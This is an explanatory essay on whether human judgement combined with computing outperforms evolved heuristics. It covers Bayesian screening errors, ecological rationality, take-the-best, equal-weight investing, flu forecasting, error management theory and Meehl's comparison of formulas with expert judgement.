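# Can human judgement combined with computing outperform evolved heuristics?

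## What are evolved heuristics, and what would count as outperforming them?

A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that ignores part of the available information. A traveller who picks the fullest restaurant without reading a menu uses one, as does a tennis fan who bets on the only player they have heard of. The economist Herbert Simon brought the idea into the study of decisions in the 1950s, arguing that people short of time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented errors that such shortcuts cause. From the 1990s other psychologists replied that simple rules often predict well when the future is uncertain.

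A hospital or court can also use computers to record how thousands of past cases turned out, calculate which signs went with which outcomes, and show the result to whoever must judge the next case. Whether people do better with that help than with their shortcuts alone is largely a question for experiments, but no experiment can settle it until "better" is defined.

Judgements can be wrong because of bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average, or noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. If several doctors estimate the same patient's risk, their average squared error equals the square of their shared bias plus the variance of their estimates. Noise therefore reduces accuracy even when the errors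 cancel out on average.

### A positive test

The standard example is screening for disease. Suppose that 1% of the women in a region have breast cancer (the prevalence), and that a mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it (the sensitivity) and 9% of the women who do not (the false positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

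(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The calculation is easier with whole numbers of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and only 9 of them have cancer.

The psychologist Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes putting this question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent answered that the chance was 80% to 90%, and 19% answered 1%. The majority's error pulls the group's average far above the truth, which is bias. The answers also contain noise, because doctors given the same figures disagreed, and the risk a patient was told would have depended on which doctor she saw.

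People still make this error. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. When answers were weighted by confidence, the physicians did not score significantly better than the students, and confident mistakes outweighed confident correct answers. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because the sample was small and near misses on the open questions counted as mistakes.

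People often mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is right. If the test catches 90% of cancers, they assume a positive result is about 90% certain. How far off this shortcut is depends on how common the disease is where people use it. Hefter and colleagues reproduce figures from Germany's public health institute for a coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. When one person in ten has the infection, a positive result is right 81.6% of the time, so the shortcut's answer of 80% is close. When five people in 10,000 have it, a positive result is right only 2% of the time, and the shortcut's answer is forty times too high.

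### How much of this is evolution?

An evolved heuristic is a heuristic that relies on capacities shaped by natural selection, usually with a good deal of further tuning by learning. Mammography is too recent for natural selection to have produced a rule for reading mammograms, but selection may well have shaped the capacities such a rule relies on, such as memory for how often things happen or quick alarm at movement.

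One argument for evolution starts from the version of the cancer problem stated in whole people. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 final-year medical students. About a third solved a problem stated in percentages, while 68% solved one stated in counts. After an hour's training, the figures rose to 64% and 89%. One problem was about mushrooms and the other about a choir, so part of the gap may not be due to the format. Gigerenzer's explanation is that people met information as counts long before anyone invented probability theory. Hefter and colleagues present this alongside a rival explanation, that counts make it easier to see which group is part of which. Both explanations predict better performance with counts, so that result doesn't favour either one.

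Animal studies seem to give stronger evidence that a bias evolved, though they do not settle the question. One example is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, monkeys that received fruit preferred to keep fruit and monkeys that received cereal preferred to keep cereal, though they liked the two equally. Capuchins and humans last shared an ancestor more than 30 million years ago, which suggests that the effect is old. But *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports that it varied among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers of northern Tanzania. The researchers gave 91 adults a packet of biscuits, and later a lighter, and offered to swap each for a similar one. Since chance decided who got which item, people with no special attachment to their own should swap about half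 the time. People in remote camps swapped 53% of the time, compared with only 25% for those near a village that tourists visit.

So the people whose lives most resembled the ancestral pattern lacked the supposedly ancestral bias. Tourism had brought the second group money, new goods and contact with strangers all at once, and Apicella and colleagues do not attribute the difference to any one of these. They suggest that the underlying mechanism is very old but produces the bias only in certain surroundings.

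Van Eyghen (2022), in *Cognitive Bias*, reviews what evidence could separate an inherited bias from an acquired one. An inherited bias should appear in very young children, vary little between cultures, and return when people are under time pressure. Its presence in other animals is weaker evidence than it seems, because animals learn too. Such evidence is scarce, so Van Eyghen appeals to simplicity, which he thinks favours learning, but that is a weak reason to choose a side. Still, it seems right to treat "evolved" as shorthand for a mixture of inheritance, culture and practice whose proportions are unknown for most heuristics. The proportions hardly affect the comparison with machines, but they matter more for training people, since a deeply rooted bias should be harder to remove.

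### Four meanings of "better"

One way of judging can be better than another by any of four standards. The first is logical consistency, which means that a person's judgements fit together and obey the rules of logic and probability. The second is accuracy, or how well judgements match the facts. The third is reproductive fitness, the standard in natural selection, which is measured by how many descendants a way of behaving leaves. The fourth is how well a person achieves their own aims. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* defines rationality by this fourth standard and adds that being rational does not always involve following logic or Bayes' rule.

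Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A doctor who believes that 30% of the women screened have cancer, and who applies Bayes' rule correctly, will put the probability of cancer after a positive test at 81%, which is nine times the correct figure. Real clinicians seem to make a similar mistake. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a survey in which practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times in common primary-care scenarios, mostly because their estimates were already too high before any test.

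A heuristic can also increase fitness without being accurate. Van Eyghen recounts Stewart Guthrie's argument that people see agents everywhere, in rustling leaves for instance, because missing a predator was far worse for an ancestor than running from nothing. Suppose that being caught is a thousand times as bad as running away. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator exceeds one in a thousand. An animal that runs from every rustle with a 1% chance of being a predator will be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be better off on average than if it had stayed. But the argument is incomplete, because an animal could accurately believe that the chance is 1% and run anyway. Selection would favour running, but it would favour a distorted belief only if an accurate one were harder or slower to form.

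Herding shows a different conflict, between fitness and the textbook rule of choosing the option with the highest average return. Suppose a herd doubles in a good year and shrinks to 30% of its size in a bad one. If the two are equally likely, the herd grows by 15% a year on average, but because growth multiplies, one year of each leaves it at 60% of its original size. A household that wants descendants should therefore act as though bad years were more likely than they are. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* derives this pessimism from a model of fitness. It also gives a real example, in which goats may yield more profit in the short run but households with a mixed herd of goats and camels last longer.

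Some monkeys fail the consistency test. *When Less Is More* (Kralik, Xu and colleagues, 2012) found that rhesus macaques preferred a favourite food alone to the same food with a lesser but welcome item added, which makes no sense if more food is better. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi, 2025) reports a similar test on twelve capuchins, which as a group chose the larger offer. But when the extra item was one they cared little for and the next offer came ten seconds later, eight of the twelve showed no preference. With thirty seconds between offers, the number fell to five. One explanation is that eating the less-liked item delays the next chance at the favourite, in which case part of the apparent irrationality is a sensible use of time.

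Success by one's own aims depends on whose aims they are. A doctor whose only aim is to miss no cancer will order a follow-up test at a 9% chance of cancer just as readily as at 80%, so mistaking 9% for 80% doesn't hinder that aim. The mistake may still do great harm to the patient, who has to get through the weeks before the follow-up. Research on people and machines mostly measures accuracy, because researchers can check it against known answers, so a good result doesn't establish success by the other three standards.

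### Where the machine comes in

Computing changes a judgement as part of a decision loop, a repeated cycle of judging, computing, acting, observing the outcome and adjusting. In breast screening, a radiologist forms a view of the scan, software calculates the probability of cancer from past cases, and the clinic decides whether to take a biopsy. If it does, the biopsy shows whether there was a cancer, and both the radiologist and the software can learn from it. Observing the outcome is the weak point in this loop. Women with a negative screening result usually have no biopsy, so a missed cancer may surface years later, or the people who missed it may never hear about it.

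A machine can play four roles in this loop. As an adviser, it offers an estimate or a recommendation, and the person decides. As a co-judge, it supplies an estimate that a fixed rule averages with the person's, so a doctor's 80% and a machine's 9% become 44.5%. As a router, it decides who handles each case. For example, it might clear the obvious scans itself and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. As a replacement, it makes the decision alone. The first three are hybrids, meaning procedures in which both a person's judgement and a machine's output affect the result. Replacement doesn't count as a hybrid just because people built the machine and chose its goal.

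Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than the person alone and the machine alone. Many researchers call the second of these complementarity, among them Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, who define it over a set of cases with known answers. If L stands for the total error on those cases, there is synergy when

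L(hybrid) < min{ L(person), L(machine) }

Suppose a radiologist misreads 20 scans in 100 and the software misreads 12. If the two together misread 15, there is augmentation, because they do better than the radiologist alone, but the clinic would do better still to use only the software. If they misread 9, there is synergy, because they do better than either alone. Whenever the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation just by accepting its answers. Synergy requires the person to add something, and working out when that is possible needs a separate mathematical treatment.

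Even synergy is a limited achievement, since two very poor judges can attain it by being slightly less poor together, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and attention required. Because it depends on known answers, a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient.

### Licklider and Engelbart

The hybrid programme goes back to two American documents from the early 1960s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers. His evidence for the need came from 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as working time. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Once the figures were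 comparable, he needed only seconds to see what they meant. Licklider admitted that he was a weak sample because he had observed only himself.

He divided the labour accordingly. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which he thought too numerous to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and, where there was enough basis for it, evaluate proposed actions statistically. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" but considered them flexible, whereas machines were fast and accurate but bound by their programs. He distinguished this partnership from systems meant to be fully automatic, in which the remaining staff did whatever had proved too hard to automate.

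*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, treats the problem solver as a wider unit, made up of a trained human being together with language, methods and artefacts, including the computer. In its example, an architect works at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect proposes the layout and judges how the building sits on its hillside. The computer redraws the view after every change and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart expected such help to change how people worked as well as how fast they worked. If a machine made it easy to rearrange text, a writer could write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards, and that new habit would make further habits practical.

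Engelbart also wrote of "synergism", using a dictionary's sense of a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. The modern standard instead compares the hybrid with the better of its two members. Engelbart and Licklider both measured the gain they hoped for against a person working unaided, which is now called augmentation. Licklider had a reason for not promising more, because he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he presented the partnership as temporary. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

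## When are evolved heuristics hard to beat?

A shortcut that misleads people in one setting can serve them well in another. Gigerenzer calls the fit between a heuristic and its surroundings ecological rationality. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) illustrates it with a baseball player running to catch a high ball. Players keep their eyes on the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This takes them to where the ball comes down without having to calculate the landing point from the wind and the ball's speed, angle and spin. Dogs chase frisbees in a similar way. The rule relies on an evolved ability to track moving objects, and it works only once the ball is high in the air. Earlier in the flight, the player needs a different version of it.

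A tennis fan who has heard of only one player in a match can bet on that player. How well this rule works also depends on the setting. Newspapers write more about players who win, so recognising a name is a clue to skill. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the rule predicted the Wimbledon men's matches of 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings and the seedings. A fan who has heard of every player can't use it.

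Gigerenzer and Brighton argue on statistical grounds that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when the information is free and there is unlimited time to think about it. This claim is stronger than psychologists' usual explanation, which was that people who use heuristics accept less accuracy in return for less effort.

### Why ignoring information can help

Anyone who learns a rule from past cases has seen only a sample of them, and a different sample would have taught a slightly different rule. Suppose that an outcome y equals some true pattern f(x) plus chance variation with variance σ², and that f̂(x) is the prediction of a rule learned from a sample. For a new case, the expected squared error is

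E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. The third is irreducible noise, the chance variation in outcomes that no rule can remove. The formula resembles the earlier one for doctors' estimates, except that the scatter now comes from which cases the rule happened to learn from.

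Imagine a new clinic whose manager wants to predict how long patients will stay. The true average is 6 days, individual stays vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 days, and the national average is 5 days. If the manager just uses the national figure, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is zero. If the manager averages the clinic's own first n patients, the bias is zero and the variance is 16/n. After 4 patients that variance is 4, so the manager would do better to ignore the clinic's own records. The two methods draw level at 16 patients, and after 100 the clinic's own average is well ahead, with an error of 0.16 against 1. (Irreducible noise adds 16 to all of these figures.)

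Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to show that a simple model can predict better than a flexible one. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days. They also invented a town whose true temperature pattern they knew. There, a curve too simple to match the pattern predicted better than one flexible enough to match it exactly, because the flexible curve also fitted random variation in the sample.

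The formula assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the clinic starts to admit sicker patients, its old records pull the average towards an outdated figure, and the longer the records, the more slowly the average adjusts. Using only last month's patients avoids that problem but increases variance. So a rule that ignores information is hardest to beat when data are few, outcomes are noisy, or the world changes quickly.

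### Take-the-best

The heuristic that researchers have tested most thoroughly against statistics is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses yes-or-no clues, called cues, and ranks them by validity:

validity = right predictions / (right predictions + wrong predictions)

Suppose you want to know which of two houses will sell for more. Among past pairs in which only one house had a garage, the house with the garage sold for more in 24 pairs and for less in 6, so the validity of the garage cue is 24/30, or 0.80. Here are four such cues for two invented houses:

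| Cue | Validity | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bathroom | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Garage | 0.80 | no | yes |
| Garden | 0.70 | yes | no |
| Near a station | 0.60 | yes | no |

You start with the most valid cue, a second bathroom. Both houses have one, so you go on to the garage. Only House B has a garage, so you stop and predict that House B will sell for more. You never look at the garden or the station, although both favour House A. With a simpler rule called tallying, you would count the cues in favour of each house and choose House A by three to two.

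Which answer is better depends on how much each cue matters. Suppose the four features, in order, add 8, 4, 2 and 1 units to a house's price. House A then scores 11 and House B scores 12, so take-the-best is right to pick House B. It is right whenever each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, because the later cues can't reverse the decision. If the features add 4, 3, 2 and 2 units instead, House A wins by 8 to 7 and take-the-best is wrong.

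*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a competition on 20 real data sets, covering subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and homelessness in American cities. Each data set contained between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers trained every method on a random half of the objects in each data set and tested it on pairs from the other half. The main rival to the heuristics was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues to best fit the data.

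On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used all the available cues, an average of 7.7.

Take-the-best's lead over regression was small, and the design of the test may have contributed to it. The researchers split most measurements at the midpoint to make yes-or-no cues, such as whether a house was large or small, which removed detail that regression could have used. More powerful methods also did better than regression. On the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, was on average up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best, though it took days of computing.

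In another test, on the populations of German cities, take-the-best beat several machine-learning methods of the time at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton trace its success to ranking cues one at a time and ignoring the overlap between them. When they modified it to account for overlap, its accuracy fell to the level of its rivals. Estimating overlap from a few cases adds variance, and here the extra variance added more error than the information removed. Ignoring overlap doesn't always help, though. In an artificial setting they built, take-the-best had no bias and still lost to the version that considers overlap.

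The competition compared procedures, and no person made any of the judgements. Take-the-best also had help that an unaided person lacks, because the researchers calculated its cue ranking from recorded outcomes. A version that picked cues in random order was right on only 65% of new cases, worse than regression. Much of the heuristic's advantage therefore came from a small computation on past results, and someone who ranks the cues from casual memory may not have that advantage.

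People can learn when to use such a rule. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Over time, their choices moved towards take-the-best if the feedback mostly agreed with it, and away from it if the feedback came mostly from a rule that weighs all the cues.

### Equal shares and last week's flu

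Investing is a harder test, because the rival methods took decades to develop. The simplest rule is to divide money equally among the available assets. A rabbi gave similar advice in about the fourth century, recommending that people keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third on hand. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk, but Gigerenzer and Brighton report that he split his own retirement savings equally.

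DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month in the main test, they used the previous 120 months of returns to calculate each model's portfolio, which they then held for one month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by its standard deviation. None of the 14 models consistently beat the equal split.

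*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, compares the two methods on funds that follow sectors of the US stock market. With hindsight, Markowitz's method could have reached a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, about twice the equal split's 0.19. Using only past data, it reached 0.08. A small example shows why. Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, are equally risky and move almost exactly together, so the sensible choice is to put half the money in each. Markowitz's formula makes no allowance for estimation error, so if an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it, paid for by betting 535% against the other.

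According to the draft, Markowitz's method needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split for a portfolio of 25 assets. Yuan and Zhou (2023) reach a similar figure using a different mathematical method in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. They also prove that the equal split is close to the best possible portfolio when there are many assets, a single common factor drives their returns, and the remaining risks cancel out. But when the number of assets is small relative to the amount of data, they find that combining the equal split with an estimated portfolio beats the equal split alone.

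Optimisers did better on more recent data. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with returns up to 2023. Again, no method beat the equal split on every data set, but more methods beat it on some. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for the equal split on one set of 24 US stock portfolios, but it still lost on the sector funds, with 0.14 against 0.22. An investor who knew in advance which kind of data they had would gain from optimising, but these results don't show how to tell.

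The influenza test concerns conditions that change quickly. Google Flu Trends estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu from people's Google searches. Its engineers selected 45 search variables from 50 million queries. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which arrived outside the usual season, and the engineers responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google closed it in 2015.

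*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal the latest share reported by the US public health agency. Over the service's whole life, from March 2007 to August 2015, the recency rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's model by 0.38.

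That comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it was, because the researchers used figures that the agency had revised after publication. With the figures as first published, the only ones a forecaster would have had at the time, the average errors were 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google. A simple regression on last week's figure alone did better than both, at 0.24. So the test shows that one elaborate model was poor and that last week's figure contains most of what a forecaster needs, but not that the recency rule is the best way to use that figure. The rule is always a week behind in a growing epidemic, and *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* proposes a variant that expects the latest trend to continue. Both versions depend on a national system that collects reports from doctors every week, so neither is an example of intuition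 outperforming data.

Managers at an airline and a clothing firm already used a rule that is closer to ordinary human judgement, treating customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model did equally well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a study of 60 data sets, covering matters such as repeat purchases and hospital admissions, in which a rule of this kind beat random forests, a widely used machine-learning method.

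### Letting the data correct the heuristic

In the clinic example, the manager can mix the national average with the clinic's own, and at every sample size the best mixture has a smaller error than either average alone. After 4 patients, the best mixture gives the clinic's own average a weight of 20% and has an error of 0.80, compared with 1 for the national average and 4 for the clinic's. After 16 patients, the best weight is 50% and the error is 0.50. After 100 patients, the best weight is 86% and the error is 0.14.

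This is the main reply to Gigerenzer's argument, and Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, work it out for tallying and take-the-best. A prior is what a forecaster assumes before seeing the data. Their starting point is ridge regression, a method that chooses the cue weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X holds the cues and y the outcomes. The first part measures how badly the weights fit the past, and the second penalises large weights. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero. Parpart and colleagues prove that if the forecaster already knows the direction of each cue, the weights also become equal relative to one another, which turns the method into tallying. A related model, in which the prior makes the method disregard the overlap between cues, becomes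 take-the-best as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Each heuristic is therefore at the opposite end of a scale from ordinary regression.

They then tested the whole scale on the 20 data sets from the earlier competition, repeating each test on 1,000 random splits. A prior of medium strength did best on all 20. They conclude that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world, and that discarding information is never the best approach. They also show how the older results arose, using house-price predictions in which take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

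Gigerenzer and Brighton would accept much of this, since they cite ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias. The dispute is over whether anyone can find the right mixture in practice. To calculate the 20% weight for the clinic, the manager needs to know that the national figure is wrong by one day, and a manager who knew that would correct the figure instead. Similarly, Parpart and colleagues show that a good strength exists for each data set, but a forecaster has to choose the strength before seeing the new cases. Their test was also easier for flexible methods than the original test, because they divided pairs of houses between training and testing, so the same house could appear in both. Even so, statisticians can estimate a suitable strength by holding back some of their data and checking which strength predicts it best, and a rough estimate is often enough.

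*Robust priors for regularized regression (2020)* turns the idea into a practical method by using tallying or take-the-best as the starting assumption of a regression. The heuristic guides the predictions when data are scarce, but more data can outweigh it. The mixtures of equal and estimated portfolios that Yuan and Zhou recommend work the same way. Heuristics are therefore hard to beat mainly for methods that start from the data alone. A small sample is much less likely to mislead a computer that starts from the heuristic and departs from it only as the evidence grows, although a sudden change in the world still can.

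### When one mistake costs more than another

So far accuracy has been the standard. A rule can also be hard to beat because it makes the cheaper kind of mistake, as the animal that ran from every rustle did. Someone who sees a long thin shape on a path can jump back from a stick, which is a false alarm, or tread on a snake, which is a miss. If p is the probability that the shape is a snake, jumping is the better choice when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

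p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, this gives a threshold for p:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a bite is 200 times as bad as a needless jump, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Suppose that a walker meets 1,000 such shapes, of which 20 are snakes, and that missing a snake does 200 times as much harm as jumping at a stick. A careful walker who jumps only when a snake seems more likely than not misses 8 snakes and jumps at 5 sticks. Those 13 mistakes do 8 × 200 + 5 = 1,605 units of harm. A nervous walker misses 1 snake and jumps at 300 sticks. Those 301 mistakes do 200 + 300 = 500 units of harm. The nervous walker makes about 23 times as many mistakes but suffers less than a third of the harm.

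Error management theory applies this reasoning to evolution. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that if one kind of mistake was more harmful than the other throughout our evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind. They use the theory to explain a wide range of biases, from judgements of when an approaching object will arrive to people's expectations of their own future. The case is more convincing for approaching objects, where it is fairly clear which mistake was worse. For something as general as optimism, a researcher can too easily choose assumptions about ancestral harms that give the desired answer.

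The arithmetic alone supports a bias in action but not in belief. As with the rustling leaves, a distorted belief helps only if an accurate one is harder to form. McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory depends on the assumption that accurate beliefs are harder to form.

A computer can estimate the probability of a snake as accurately as the data allow, and someone can separately set the threshold for jumping, then change it when the harm from a mistake changes. If good medicine makes a bite only 10 times as bad as a needless jump, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The careful walker's 13 mistakes are then as bad as 85 needless jumps and the nervous walker's 301 are as bad as 310, so the nervous walker, who used to do better, now does worse. Changing a threshold in a program takes one line, whereas a person can't easily turn down an inherited alarm. Somebody still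 has to specify how bad each mistake is. Otherwise, a machine built only to be right as often as possible will behave like the careful walker even where the snakes are deadly.

### Three grounds for expecting to improve on evolution

If better judgement is possible, why didn't our ancestors evolve it? In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argue that anyone who proposes to enhance human beings should be able to answer this kind of question, because people who interfere with complex evolved systems they poorly understand often fail or do harm. They think a proposal deserves suspicion if it comes without an explanation of why evolution hasn't already made the improvement, and they accept three kinds of explanation. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, an online essay, applies their test to methods for thinking more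 clearly.

One explanation is that people no longer live in the environment evolution shaped them for. The consequences of mistakes may have changed, as they did for the walker, and so may the form in which information arrives, as with the percentages on a mammogram report. People also have more data. A forager had to learn from one lifetime's experience and the stories of a small group, and such small samples favour simple rules. A hospital with records of 100,000 patients can weigh many signs at once, because variance is much less of a problem in a sample that large. But some markets and epidemics change faster than records can accumulate, and simple rules keep their advantage there.

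Another explanation is that people's goals differ from fitness. A confident manner may have won allies and mates for someone whose forecasts were poor, but a patient choosing between treatments wants an accurate forecast and gains nothing from the doctor's confidence. The herding households' pessimism helped them leave descendants, but a pension fund has other aims and might do better to use the true odds. In cases like these, a tool could improve on an evolved tendency by serving a goal that selection did not favour. But the people using it have to know what they want and state it in a form the tool can use.

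The last explanation is that evolution could not reach some solutions. Selection works by small changes to existing bodies, and each change has to be useful immediately. No such series of steps gave any animal an exact memory of 10,000 cases or the ability to pool its experience with strangers on another continent. Writing, statistics and computers provide both. This is probably the best reason to expect computing to help, because a brain that can't store the cases can't calculate from them. Computing does not help where the cases are missing. For example, an investor with 25 assets needs 250 years of stable returns before Markowitz's method can be relied on to beat the heuristic.

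Bostrom and Sandberg were warning about changes to human beings themselves. Their warning applies with less force to a calculation on a screen, because the evolved capacity stays in place and the user can ignore the result. It also applies with less force to most professional judgement. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals intercept moving objects, so a fielder has little reason to replace the gaze rule with a calculation. Granting bail, choosing shares and reading mammograms are too recent for natural selection to have improved how people do them. Professionals' shortcuts for those tasks come largely from training and experience, and the quality of the shortcuts depends on how often the professionals learn that they were wrong.

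## Do formulas judge better than experts?

Parole boards, admissions committees and psychiatrists predict how people will behave, and for almost a century researchers have tested such experts against simple formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl defined the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered two ways of using facts about a person, such as age, test scores and past offences, to answer a question with only a few possible answers, such as whether the person will break parole. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, which Meehl called clinical prediction. In mechanical prediction, a clerk applies a fixed rule to the same facts, such as a points system, a table or an equation, and anyone else who applies the rule will get the same answer. An equation can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn just as it can include an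 age, because Meehl was asking only how best to combine the facts.

### The record so far

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of formulas with experts to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as the type of offence and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were in each person's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The count's predictions of parole violations were right 51% of the time. Two prison psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, even though they could leave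 doubtful cases undecided and the count covered everyone.

By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove and four colleagues later searched for every comparison on health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. Across the 136 studies in their full report, from 2000, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a draw if the gap was smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were draws. The eight studies the experts won had no profession or subject in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. Experts with more experience or training did hardly any better against the formulas.

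By the same count, in more than half of the studies the formula was not clearly more accurate than the experts. Grove and Meehl still treat a draw as favouring the formula, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect straight-line match. A formula predicts better for the people whose records were used to build it than for anyone else, so the paper corrected for this in two ways. The milder correction assumes an organisation keeps refining the formula as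 results come in, while the stricter one assumes it fits the formula once and applies it to a new group.

| What they predicted | Samples | Formula, mild correction | Formula, strict correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
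| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large. On the strict figures, the formula accounts for 16% of the variation in results and the experts for 8% (the square of each correlation). The gap for promotion disappears under the strict correction. Before any correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Formulas are still not good predictors in absolute terms, since even a correlation of 0.44 leaves four-fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained.

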